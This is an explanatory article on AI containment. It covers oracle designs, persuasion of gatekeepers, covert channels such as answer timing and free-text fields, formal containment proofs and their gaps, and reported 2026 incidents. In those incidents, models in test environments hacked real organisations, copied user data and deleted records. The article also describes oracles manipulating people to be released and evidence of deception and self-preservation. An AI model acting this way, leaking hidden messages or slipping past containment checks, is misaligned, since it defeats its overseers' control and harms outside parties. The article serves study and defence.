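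Compared with a correct label, a wrong label raised belief in a false headline by 0.71 points without a reason and 1.03 points with one. For true headlines, wrong labels lowered belief by 1.01 points without a reason and 1.41 with one. In both cases, the label alone had about 70% of the effect of a label with a reason. For trivia, adding a reason made no significant difference.

So one word can mislead people quite effectively about the question they asked, at least when they have little else to go on. But it can't change the subject, flatter the reader or ask for a favour. Preventing these is a large part of the protection that a very short answer list provides, and the headline experiment didn't measure it. The experiment also used GPT-3, which is now very old. A current model would presumably write better reasons, so a bare label would account for a smaller share of the total effect.

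Removing the AI's reasons also has a drawback, because it leaves readers with less to check. Danry and colleagues found that people were less likely to believe a false headline when the AI's reason didn't logically support its verdict. When the AI gave only a label, people had no bad reasoning to notice, and those who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers.

### Limiting the subject

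An interface can also restrict what the AI talks about, which might reduce persuasion far more than a word limit does. The evidence for this is indirect and comes from an experiment on whether a company could secretly influence its customers over many weeks.

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot and got 3,160 people to use it for everyday tasks. After a month, some began receiving a version that followed secret instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. Others used an ordinary version for the same eight weeks and then had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued with them about basic income.

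Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views normally differ). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote, that would be a shift of about 1 percentage point for the secret persuasion and 21 for the open conversation. The weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect of the secret persuasion grew over time.

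The secret persuader brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw the subject mentioned. Velez and colleagues had already added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Rarity doesn't fully explain the weak effect, because even among people the arguments reached, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The chatbot's remarks on the subject were also short, at about 54 words in a typical conversation compared with 212 for the open persuader, and they came in the middle of a discussion about something else.

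An AI is apparently a weak persuader if it has to wait for its subject to come up and then can't dwell on it. A company might therefore get a lot of protection from an AI that answers only engineering questions, since the AI would have to bring up any other subject itself, and somebody might notice. People did notice the secret persuader to some extent. They rated it as slightly more biased than the ordinary chatbot and were less willing to keep using it.

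Still, this chatbot was told to be discreet and could mention basic income no more than once per conversation. An AI that was not trying to avoid notice could push harder. Restricting what an AI can discuss also helps little when its job is to advise on the decision it is trying to influence, such as whether a new model is safe to release. And people's opinions about one policy may not develop in the same way as their general habit of following an AI's advice, which could still grow over time.

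### Personal information, voice and bigger models

Evidence is mixed on whether withholding information about the reader makes an AI less persuasive. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some studies found that tailoring messages to the reader added about 3 percentage points to an AI's persuasive effect, while others found little or no benefit. Personalisation may affect how people behave towards the AI more than it strengthens any one argument. *Tailored to you*, a 2026 study of 992 people who asked language models for advice on five consecutive days, found that personalised models changed how people sought advice and shared information. If a model's memory leads people to tell it more, wiping that memory could protect them even if it doesn't make the model's arguments less persuasive.

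There is even less evidence on whether keeping an AI to text makes it less persuasive. AI systems can persuade by voice. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had 616 people talk aloud with an AI about feminism, and opinions moved towards whichever side the AI took. All the conversations were spoken, so the results don't show whether voice is more persuasive than text. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) included both, but only 24 people used audio, which is too few for a reliable comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research on political messages in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text. A text-only rule may prevent other problems, such as an AI imitating somebody's boss on the phone, but nobody has shown that it makes an AI much less persuasive.

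Persuasiveness also depends on the size of the model, which an interface can't change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that persuasiveness rises by about 1.8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. At that rate, a model would need about 200 times as much computing power to regain the 4.2 points the restricted AI lost. This calculation is very rough, since the trend may not continue and may not apply to short messages, but it suggests that a limit strict enough for one model may be too loose for its successors.

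### Would a persuaded person open the gate?

Moving someone 14 points on a survey scale is a much smaller step than getting them to connect an AI to the internet. Changing a survey answer has no consequences for the participant. The participants were also members of the public who talked to a stranger for a quarter of an hour and had no duty to resist persuasion. A trained operator might resist better, or might do worse after months of working with the same AI.

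Hackenburg and colleagues measured one action that cost people money. In their fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 17 pence, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity raised it by about 6 pence. The experiment didn't include a restricted AI, so it doesn't show how much a word limit would have reduced the AI's effect. A limit might reduce an AI's influence on actions less than its influence on opinions. Earlier research found that conversations full of information are less effective at getting people to take political action, so an AI's ability to prompt action may depend less on the facts that a word limit removes.

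An operator's mistakes may be a more realistic danger than an operator's generosity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists an experiment on sabotage in which AI raised people's error rate by 40 percentage points within half an hour. The experiment had only 108 participants, but they worked through realistic scenarios with 40,000 words of documents and $30 incentives. People have good reason to rely on an AI's summary of documents that long. Limiting the AI's words could even lead to more errors, because a shorter summary might leave out details that would have revealed a mistake.

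Persuasion also wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring for elections that are months away, but much less so for a gatekeeper, because the gatekeeper only has to stay persuaded long enough to type a command.

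All of these AI systems tried to persuade people because researchers told them to. The experiments therefore measure what an AI can do if it tries, and give very little evidence of how often a misaligned one would try, or what it would try to get.

The best-known evidence about gatekeepers is still Yudkowsky's role-playing games, in which three of five gatekeepers let him out of the imaginary box. This evidence is only anecdotal, and nobody can check what changed the gatekeepers' minds because Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret. He played the AI every time, there was no comparison group, and a gatekeeper who gave in lost some money but harmed nobody. By Yudkowsky's account, the first two gatekeepers had only about $10 to $20 at stake, and both gave in. The other three played for thousands of dollars, and only one gave in. Some may have opened the box because it made the game more interesting.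 On the other hand, Yudkowsky was a human typing at human speed, and AI systems have since beaten champion debaters at persuasion.

Unlike participants in the large experiments, the gatekeepers in the games knew beforehand exactly which request they had to refuse, and most of them agreed to it anyway. Researchers could test the effect of message limits properly by paying gatekeepers a substantial sum for holding out and comparing an AI that writes freely with one limited to 50 words, or a single word, at a time.

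## Is an AI safe if it can only choose from a short list of answers?

A short list of answers makes an AI safe only if no answer on it can do serious harm, alone or combined with other answers. A single "yes" or "no" usually meets this condition. Twenty such answers in a row can form more than a million sequences, and it is much harder to be sure that all of them are harmless.

The persuasion experiments tested systems much weaker than a superintelligence, so they don't show how short the list should be for one. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, avoid this problem by assuming the worst. Their oracle receives a question, gives one answer and gets a reward, a number it tries to make as large as possible. Only its answers leave its box. But at least one possible answer, which they call e, would lead people to release it, perhaps through a trick, a bribe or a threat,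 and escaping would earn it the largest possible reward. An intelligent oracle would therefore answer e to any question.

A design that is safe against this oracle should also be safe against weaker and friendlier ones. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose two such designs. The low-bandwidth oracle can't give the answer e because it isn't on the oracle's list. The counterfactual oracle can give e but gains nothing by doing so.

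### Which answers are safe to permit?

A low-bandwidth oracle may only pick from a short list of answers, such as "yes" and "no". For questions that need a longer reply, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest message that could lead to an escape and permitting only shorter ones, though nobody knows what that length is.

Whether an answer is safe also depends on the question. "Yes" is harmless in reply to "Is this number prime?" but could be disastrous in reply to "Should we connect you to the internet?" An answer can do harm even if it doesn't free the oracle. If the oracle wrongly approves the design of a bridge, the bridge may collapse. A short list of answers doesn't prevent such errors, so the designers have to rely on the reward to make the answers accurate.

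For example, the list might contain the companies on a stock exchange, and the question might be which company's shares will do best over the next week. The operators hear the answer, act on it, wait a week and pay the reward

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies on the list and r(o) is the rank of the one that the oracle chose. With 101 companies, the oracle gets 1 for naming the best performer, 0.5 for the 51st and 0 for the worst.

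People can use the same method when they can't define a good answer beforehand. In *Contest*, a 2019 post offering $1,000 in prizes for good questions to ask an oracle, Armstrong imagined choosing among a million AI safety projects. The oracle names a team, and people fund both that team and another picked at random. A year later, the oracle gets its reward if they judge that its team did better. But a million answers is a long list, and one of the teams on it might build something that takes control of the judging. The oracle could then get its reward by naming that team.

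### Why safe answers can combine into an unsafe message

The information in an answer depends on how many other answers the oracle could have given. A choice between two equally likely answers carries one bit, and n bits can distinguish 2ⁿ answers. Each time the oracle answers another question, the number of possible sequences of answers multiplies.

| Permitted answers | Answers given | Possible sequences | Bits |
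|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" or "no" | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 32 different codes | 1 | 32 | 5 |
| 32 different codes | 2 | 32 × 32 = 1,024 | 10 |
| "Yes" or "no" | 20 | 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 | 20 |
| "Yes", "no" or "undetermined" | 20 | 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion | 31.7 |

Adding "undetermined" to a list of two answers multiplies the number of possible sequences over twenty questions by more than 3,000. Choosing one project from a million conveys about 20 bits of information, as much as twenty answers of "yes" or "no".

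Twenty yes-or-no answers carry twenty bits, only enough to spell one four-letter word at five bits per letter. Even a superintelligence would struggle to persuade people to free it with one word. The greater danger is that people act on the answers. If they use twenty answers to narrow a million designs for a machine down to one, the oracle has chosen the design, and it may have chosen one with a flaw that helps the oracle.

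Armstrong and O'Rourke describe how splitting a question between two oracles can go wrong. Suppose people are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each oracle picks from 32 safe answers, but nobody has checked all 1,024 pairs, and one pair may be a message that frees both oracles, which would give each a reason to supply its half.

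The operators can safely combine answers if they can check each one, and give its reward, before they ask for the next. For example, one wire might be broken in a cable with 1,024 wires in 32 bundles of 32. An oracle names the bundle, a technician confirms that the break is in it, and the operators give the oracle its reward and shut it down. Then they ask another oracle which wire in the bundle is broken. The first oracle can't gain by contributing half of a dangerous message, because its reward is final before the other half exists. But if the two five-bit answers were halves of a code for a new chemical, nobody could test the first half alone, so both rewards would have to wait until people had read the whole message.

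A single oracle that answers many questions poses the same problem. If it cared about its total reward over a year, it might accept low scores on a few answers that together lead to its release. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require its reward to be episodic, meaning that the oracle cares only about the reward for the current answer.

### Rewarding an oracle only when nobody reads its answer

A counterfactual oracle earns a reward only in the cases where nobody reads its answer. It works like this:

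1. People ask about a number F that they can measure later, such as a company's profit next quarter. The oracle gives an answer, o.
2. A random device decides whether to erase the answer. It does so rarely, perhaps for one question in a hundred.
3. If the device doesn't erase the answer, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read what it wrote.
4. If the device erases the answer, nobody ever sees it. An automated system keeps a hidden copy, waits until F is known and scores the oracle on how close it came.

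The reward is R = I_E · S(F, o). I_E equals 1 if the device erased the answer and 0 if it didn't. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the average value they expect. A common choice is minus the squared error, −(F − o)². If the oracle thinks a profit of 10 and a profit of 20 are equally likely, its best answer under this rule is 15, which will be wrong by 5 either way, for an average penalty of 25. If it answers 10 instead, it will be wrong by 0 or by 10, for an average penalty of 50.

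The oracle gains nothing by manipulating its readers, because whenever people read its answer, its reward is zero whatever they do, even if they let it out. Its score counts only when nobody reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows this in a diagram of causes and effects. No path leads to the oracle's reward from the world where people read its answer, so the oracle has no incentive to influence that world.

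This protection doesn't require short answers, since the operators can ask for many numbers at once and add up the scores. The counterfactual design is closer to motivational control than to a narrow interface, because it removes a reason for the AI to misuse the channel without narrowing it.

The operators have to choose their questions carefully, though. If they ask whether a medical treatment will work, they must test the treatment whenever the device erases the answer, or the automated system will have nothing to compare the answer with. They also mustn't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle. The first oracle might predict that they will, and its answer would then describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer. A reader commenting on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a post by the AI safety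 writer Wei Dai, pointed out that this could happen by accident. If several firms ran their own oracles for the same stock market and erased answers on different days, each oracle would learn from days when the others' answers were moving prices.

Training is also slow, since the oracle learns only from erased answers. If the device erased one answer in a hundred, the operators would need to ask about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training examples. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the model of the world the AI uses for planning. People could then read every answer, but their safety would depend on the AI really planning with that model.

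### What the oracle's answer means

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the counterfactual design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the prediction, profits ranged from 0 to 25. When investors and customers could see it, the prediction was partly self-fulfilling, and the company made 70% of the profit it would have made if nobody had seen the prediction, plus 60% of the predicted profit.

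During training, the network's error fell to zero on erased answers but not on published ones. If a company would have made 6 without a published prediction, the trained network predicts 6. Once people have read that prediction, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. Under the experiment's rule, each profitable company makes 30% more than its published prediction, so the most successful one makes 32.5 instead of 25.

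The prediction of 6 is correct if nobody reads it. The only published prediction that would come true for this company is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. To know what the company will make, investors have to work out how their own reaction will affect it.

The counterfactual answer is more useful for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions they can use to prevent the predicted harm. For example, townspeople want to know how bad a flood will be if nobody builds a wall, so that they can build one.

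An honest prediction can still be dangerous if it is long enough. One entrant in Armstrong's *Contest* suggested asking a counterfactual oracle to predict the best future posts on an AI safety forum, so that researchers could read them early. Another reader asked what would happen if a misaligned AI had written some of those posts to manipulate people. The oracle would then pass on the manipulation even if it had no goal of manipulating anyone. Asking only about the near future, or about a private forum with trusted members, would lower this risk.

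### Predictions that make themselves true

A low-bandwidth oracle always has readers, so its answers can change the events they describe. Researchers call this performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the subject, gives the example of credit scoring, where customers may rearrange their finances to suit the scoring model until it no longer works.

Armstrong and O'Rourke advise using a low-bandwidth oracle only for questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. For example, if one company is far ahead of its rivals, naming it won't change which company does best. The worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it.

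A proper scoring rule doesn't solve this problem. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, consider a newspaper's AI that announces the probability p of a run on a bank. Because depositors react to the announcement, the true probability becomes

p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The three announcements that come true under this formula are 10%, 60% and 90%. The table shows how an AI would score on squared error, where lower is better.

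| Announced probability of a run | Resulting probability | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The honest predictions of 10% and 90% get equal scores, so the AI has no reason to prefer the one that probably saves the bank. It gets the best score by falsely announcing that a run is certain. That announcement makes a run 94.6% likely, and the outcome is then so predictable that the AI's average error is lower than for any honest answer. An AI that only wants to improve its score would therefore make this announcement and probably ruin the bank, even with no wish to harm it.

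Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule rewards inaccurate predictions in some situations, even where only one honest answer exists. In their simulations, the AI's highest-scoring answer was often wrong by more than 5 to 10%. If there are only two possible outcomes and predictions have a limited effect on them, designers can choose a scoring rule that brings the highest-scoring answer as close to an honest one as they like, but this is impossible with three or more outcomes.

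### Taking away the choice between self-fulfilling answers

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) wants to stop an oracle from choosing between several self-fulfilling answers, because a capable AI could use that choice to bring about whichever outcome it preferred. He doesn't try to remove the answer's influence, since people consult an oracle in order to be influenced by it. He also rejects the counterfactual design for questions whose answers are meant to influence people, because anyone who has read the answer is no longer in the world it describes.

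In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also see the answer. If the oracle announces 0.1, the probability becomes 0.1, and the same is true of 0.8 and 0.9. The oracle's choice among these numbers therefore decides the company's future, for reasons unrelated to the question. Heitzig's oracle instead reports a set of probabilities, and a rule fixed in advance determines which set.

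A loose rule would accept any set that contains the probability resulting from its own announcement. This leaves the oracle too much choice. The set containing only 0.1 passes, as does the set containing only 0.9, and so does the useless set of everything from 0 to 1. Heitzig therefore also considers readers who concentrate on one part of the set. He requires that

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C },

where C is the set that the oracle reports, C′ is any part of it, and f(C′) is the probability of success if the oracle announces C′. Whichever part readers act on, the resulting probability must be in the set, and the set may contain nothing else. An established theorem guarantees that there is a smallest set of this kind, and the oracle has to report that one.

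A program can build the set from the bottom up. It starts with the startup's chances if the oracle gives no answer, which are 0.4 in the example. It adds the probability that would result from announcing 0.4, which is about 0.31, then the probability that would result from announcing 0.31, and so on. Since 0.4 is below the tipping point at 0.8, each announcement makes investors gloomier, and the numbers fall towards 0.1. If the oracle may report only a continuous range, and people react to a range no more strongly than to the numbers in it, the answer is the range from 0.1 to 0.4. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because announcements starting from 0.4 would never lead to them. Heitzig also offers a more even-handed rule that includes every self-fulfilling answer. In his example, this gives a range from 0.1 to 0.9, from which the founder learns very little.

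The rule removes the oracle's choice only at the last step. An AI still has to estimate how people would react to answers that nobody announces, and no later event can show whether those estimates were right. Heitzig lists this as an open question. An AI that misreported these estimates could still shift the range.

Bengio and colleagues would make the choice by written rules instead. Their AI predicts what would follow from each possible announcement. Separate software that people can audit then picks one of the self-fulfilling answers, and it could pick the least harmful one. Heitzig offers his rule as a neutral replacement for that step, but neutrality isn't always desirable. Most depositors would rather hear "10%" and keep their savings than read an impartial range that includes the collapse of their bank. Heitzig's rule is more attractive where people disagree about which outcome is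 best.

### One bit per use

An answer can be long and still leave the AI no room for a hidden message. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends an approach in which software checks an AI's outputs against a formal safety specification before anyone uses them. It suggests requiring proof that the AI's solution is correct and that it is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that solution or decline to, so its choice conveys at most one bit.

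For example, people might ask for the prime factors of a 600-digit number, from smallest to largest. The answer could run to hundreds of digits, but changing any of them would make it wrong, so the AI can't use them to hide a message. If people ask for a bridge design instead, countless designs would satisfy the same specification, and the AI's choice among them can carry information that nobody notices. For such tasks, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests limiting how much information that choice can carry, which gives a weaker guarantee but is easier to achieve.

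One bit per use protects people only if somebody also limits the number of uses. After twenty uses, there are again more than a million possible patterns of answers and refusals. An AI could solve the problems that help it and decline the ones that would help people control it. To set the limit, people would have to know how many bits from a hostile superintelligence a person can safely receive, and nobody has measured this. A 50-word message carries a few hundred bits, and the persuasion experiments tested nothing between that and a one-word label. The safe number probably also depends on how fast the bits arrive. A thousand bits in a minute seem more dangerous than a thousand over a year, which gives readers time to think and consult each other.

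The AI can also send information through the time it takes to answer. For example, it might be allowed to say only "yes" or "no" while a computer records the time of each answer to a tenth of a second. By choosing among the 1,024 possible moments in a little over 102 seconds, the AI could add 10 bits to the one in the answer. Twenty answers could then carry 220 bits instead of 20. People wouldn't notice most of these differences, though they might interpret a long pause as doubt, but a program with access to the log could decode them all. The operators can prevent this by releasing every answer after exactly two minutes and treating a missing answer as "no". Power use and heat can leak information too, so any count of bits is reliable only if the isolation is perfect.

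### Do today's language models meet the conditions?

Both designs need perfect isolation. A low-bandwidth oracle also needs a list of answers that people know to be safe, while a counterfactual oracle needs an AI that pursues the reward its designers chose. If training gives the AI the wrong aims, a low-bandwidth oracle may mislead people but can only send answers on the list, whereas a counterfactual oracle can write anything to its readers. Combining the two designs would be safer than relying on the reward alone.

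Wei Dai thinks it was wrong, or at least misleading, for Armstrong and O'Rourke to call their designs safe, partly because training may not produce a model that pursues the intended reward. One model might try to make its real error small, while another tries to make the recorded error small. They behave identically until they get a chance to tamper with the record, so no one can tell them apart by their earlier scores.

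Rewarding an AI after each question also doesn't guarantee that it will act only to get that question's reward. A reader of Dai's post described a training method that scrambles a model completely whenever it fails and leaves it unchanged whenever it succeeds. After a long time, the surviving model will probably be one that also acts to secure its future successes, even though each reward depended on a single question. The usual training methods, which correct a model in many small steps, have no obvious tendency to produce such a model, but they might still do so by accident.

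Today's language models can easily be limited to a short list of answers, because ordinary software can discard every other output. Their early training also resembles the counterfactual design. A language model first learns to predict existing text, and Oesterheld and colleagues note that the standard measure of error for this task is a proper scoring rule. People wrote the text before the model predicted it, so the model can't improve its score by influencing them. The resemblance is weaker for newer text, some of which comes from earlier models or from people who had read those models' output.

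In later training, evaluators read the model's answers, and developers reward the ones the evaluators prefer. Bengio and colleagues object that this explicitly rewards outputs for their effect on the people judging them. Unlike a counterfactual oracle, a chatbot trained this way may get a higher reward for winning over a reader.

There is also reason to doubt that current models pursue only what their developers intended. Bengio and colleagues cite mounting evidence of deception and self-preservation, and of models that recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. The counterfactual design offers some protection against that last problem, because the random device makes its choice after the AI has answered, so the AI can't tell whether this answer will be scored. Developers could borrow the idea by withholding a random sample of a chatbot's real answers from users and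 training it only on those. But they would need an automatic way to check later whether each of those answers was right, and none exists for most of what people ask a chatbot.

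## Can software guarantee that an AI uses only the permitted channel?

Software can guarantee that an AI's requests never cause a forbidden action, but only if the AI has no other way to act. Researchers have proved such a guarantee for one small program. Ensuring that the AI has no other way to act is harder. In 2026, AI models broke into real organisations' computers from test environments that the testers believed had no internet access.

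Moon and Varshney call their method containment verification and compare it to safety devices in engineering. A nuclear reactor's control rods drop by gravity if the system holding them up loses power, and a relief valve opens at a set pressure no matter what caused the pressure to rise. Both work even if everything else in the plant has failed. Containment verification is meant to block forbidden actions in the same way, regardless of the AI's capabilities or goals.

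### How can a proof cover an AI that nobody understands?

When an AI agent opens a file or sends a message, its model writes a request, and an ordinary program around the model, the agentic framework, carries it out. Moon and Varshney's proof covers only the framework. They model the AI as an empty procedure that may return any request the form allows, so the proof can't depend on the AI being honest, stupid or well trained.

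Suppose an agent has to summarise confidential files. It may read the files in one folder but must not send them to anybody. Its form has four commands.

| Request | What the framework does | Does a file leave the computer? |
|---|---|---|
| Read, with a file name | Shows the AI the file if it is in the folder, and otherwise refuses | No |
| Write, with some text | Saves the text in the folder as a summary | No |
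| Send, with an address and some text | Refuses | No |
| Finish | Stops | No |

No file has left the computer before the agent starts. The agent's next request must be one of these four, and none of them sends a file, so no file has left after that request either. The same reasoning applies to every later request. A test could only try some of the possible sequences of requests, but this argument covers all of them, whatever the AI's reasons for making each request.

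The designer could go further and leave "Send" off the form, so that the AI couldn't even request that action. Moon and Varshney favour such narrow forms because "an agent that cannot issue an action cannot succeed at it."

### The two assumptions of the theorem

A real framework is more complicated than a four-row table, so Moon and Varshney prove their result in two stages. They write a simplified model of the framework, which plays the part of the table, and a policy Π(s, a, e, s′). The policy is a condition on the state before a step (s), the action that the AI requests (a), the effect that follows (e) and the state afterwards (s′). In the example, the policy is that e is never "a file leaves the computer". Their soundness theorem then makes two assumptions:

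1. The simplified model obeys the policy for every possible sequence of requests.
2. The real framework follows the simplified model. They start in matching states, and whatever the framework does in response to a request, the model has a matching step for the same request. If the model's step obeys the policy, so does the framework's.

The framework therefore obeys the policy at every step, whichever AI makes the requests. Any run of the framework can be matched step by step with a run of the model. The model's run obeys the policy by the first assumption, and by the second, so does the framework's run.

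Proving the second assumption exposes ordinary programming mistakes. Suppose a programmer adds a feature that emails a file to the developers whenever the agent fails to read it. Nothing in the simplified model matches that email, so the proof fails. Moon and Varshney write their proofs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, which would reject the program. The theorem that containment is undecidable in general doesn't prevent this check, because Dafny only has to check this one program.

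### What the PocketFlow proof covers

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines that passes requests from a language model to the code that carries them out. They proved that an agent using it can read files only inside its assigned folder, use only approved tools, and take no more than a set number of steps. Dafny checked each path through the program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds, then translated the verified code into Python to run. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden requests, the Python version let through only the permitted ones.

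PocketFlow's form has only four kinds of request. Moon and Varshney leave larger frameworks, which may have dozens, to future work.

Language models wrote the specification and the proofs, which makes this kind of work much cheaper. But a model that can see the program might write a safety rule that merely describes what the program already does, so Moon and Varshney hid the program from the model while it wrote the rules. They also broke the proofs on purpose to check that Dafny would reject them.

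When Moon and Varshney let the model see the program for comparison, an empty rule still passed every check. The agent in that test could read documents from an approved list, but the template for the safety rules had a place only for tools. The model left the record of tools blank, and Dafny confirmed that every tool in the record was approved, which was true only because the record contained no tools. The rule did not restrict which documents the agent read. Moon and Varshney conclude that the checks need another step to make sure that each rule applies to something.

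### What people still have to trust

A proof's trusted base is everything that the proof doesn't establish but that must be right for the guarantee to hold in practice. The method's great attraction is that this base doesn't include the AI, its training or its instructions. But people still have to trust the policy, the definitions that match the model to the framework, Dafny and its compiler, and a small piece of code that passes on the AI's requests.

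The policy is easy to get slightly wrong. PocketFlow's proved rule for reading files requires a file's path to begin with the name of the assigned folder. On most computers, a folder can contain a link to a file outside it, and the path to that link also begins with the folder's name. Unless other software deals with such links, an agent could read an outside file without breaking the rule.

The guarantee also has two limits that better proofs of this kind wouldn't remove. First, the proof covers only effects that pass through the interface it describes. If the agent also has a direct network connection, the proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover that connection. It also doesn't cover hardware faults, information leaked through timing, or bugs in the operating system. Moon and Varshney mention a Linux flaw that went undiscovered for nearly a decade, and they recommend running the framework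 inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits the damage from such bugs. Second, the interface itself can permit too much. If one permitted request is "run any command", proving that the agent makes only permitted requests guarantees almost nothing.

The proof also doesn't cover whether the AI's words are true or honest. The agent in the example could write a summary that leaves out a serious safety problem, and the framework would save it as usual. The summary could also persuade its reader to email the files to somebody, and the software would still have worked correctly because the AI itself sent nothing.

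### Why fixed fields can only lose information

Replacing free text with fixed fields reduces what an AI can pass on, and can never increase it. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Suppose an AI reads a secret file and writes a page about it. A program then reads the page and replaces it with one of three labels, "safe", "unsafe" or "unclear". Anyone who had the page could run the same program and get the same label, so the label can't reveal anything about the file that the page doesn't.

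In symbols, if X is the file, Y the page and Z the label, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I is the number of bits that one thing carries about another. The program has to work from the page alone. If it also looked at the file, the label might reveal something that the AI had left out.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) applies the inequality to agents. Software between the AI and the computer reduces each request to the name of an approved command, or to a refusal if the command isn't approved. With D approved commands, each request can carry at most log₂(D + 1) bits. Seven commands and a refusal make eight possibilities, or 3 bits. A hundred requests could still carry 300 bits, about as much as a short message.

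This limit counts only the names of the commands, and most useful commands have other fields. A payment form with 50 possible payees and whole-pound amounts from £1 to £100 has 5,000 valid versions. Counting a refusal as one more option, it can carry up to 12.3 bits. Adding an 18-character reference made of letters, digits and spaces would add about 94 bits. An AI sending a hidden message could put most of it in the reference, even though that looks like the least important part of the form.

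Even a single bit can do serious harm if it is an order to delete a database.

Safe answers from a short list can combine into an unsafe message, and short forms do help with this weakness. With ten approved commands and a refusal, there are 11⁸, or about 214 million, possible sequences of eight requests. A computer can check them all for forbidden combinations of actions, as Metere proposes, though the result covers only sequences of that length. The check also works only if the software intercepts every request, as Moon and Varshney's guarantee requires too.

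### Connections that change after somebody checks them

Inspecting a system for other connections isn't always enough, because its connections may change afterwards. *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) gives an example with four computers, numbered 0 to 3. The operators want to keep 0 and 1 separate from 2 and 3. At even-numbered steps, the network links 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. At odd-numbered steps, it links 0 with 2 and 1 with 3. Somebody who inspects the network at an even step finds nothing to block, but a message can go from 0 to 1 at that step and from 1 to 3 at the next.

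The problem is much worse in a larger network of the same design. Takashita simulated one with 16,384 computers and a cycle of 14 steps, in which links between the two halves are active at only one step. An inspection at a random moment finds no links between the halves 93% of the time, yet the operators would have to block 8,192 links to separate the halves permanently. The mistake is harder to notice if the network also has two permanent links between the halves, because the inspector usually finds and blocks those two and has no reason to suspect the other 8,192. An inspector who watches for half the cycle has a 50% chance of seeing the step at which the other links are active.

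In ordinary networks, the number of links visible at one moment is a much better guide to how many would need blocking over time. In records of the internet's large-scale structure, the number that would have needed blocking over two years was at most twice the number visible at a typical moment, after Takashita allowed for growth. The enormous gap arose in a network designed to change its connections.

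Some AI agents have a milder form of this problem because they load tools as they need them. Takashita found that only 30% of one coding agent's tools were visible at the start of a session. Even with every tool named for a particular effect removed, the agent could still produce five of ten effects by running general commands. A list of forbidden tools therefore gives much weaker protection than a form with only a few permitted requests.

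The alternative is to check every path a program could take instead of only the ones people have seen it take. Takashita tried this on a share-trading program whose AI component was never supposed to place orders. The existing safety test searched the component's code for forbidden names. One of those names appeared nowhere in the program, and the functions that actually placed and sold orders weren't on the list. Takashita planted eight security holes. The old test caught two, and the check of all possible paths caught all eight. Planted holes are probably easier to find than accidental ones, since the person who built the check also chose the holes.

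### The test environments that were online

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then got into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, which develops Claude, responded by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), says that Claude models had also broken into outside organisations' systems. The test environment was already connected to the internet, so the models hadn't needed to escape it.

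The models were doing hacking exercises in which they had to retrieve secret information from a fictional company's network. Their instructions said they had no internet access. This was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the exercises, and neither company knew the models had access. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach at first hadn't noticed the break-ins either.

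In September, Anthropic published a fuller account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth incident from January. By then, Anthropic had searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as serious. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records. A third model stopped when it identified its target as real. It may have stopped by chance, since it usually continued when Anthropic reran the exercise from earlier points.

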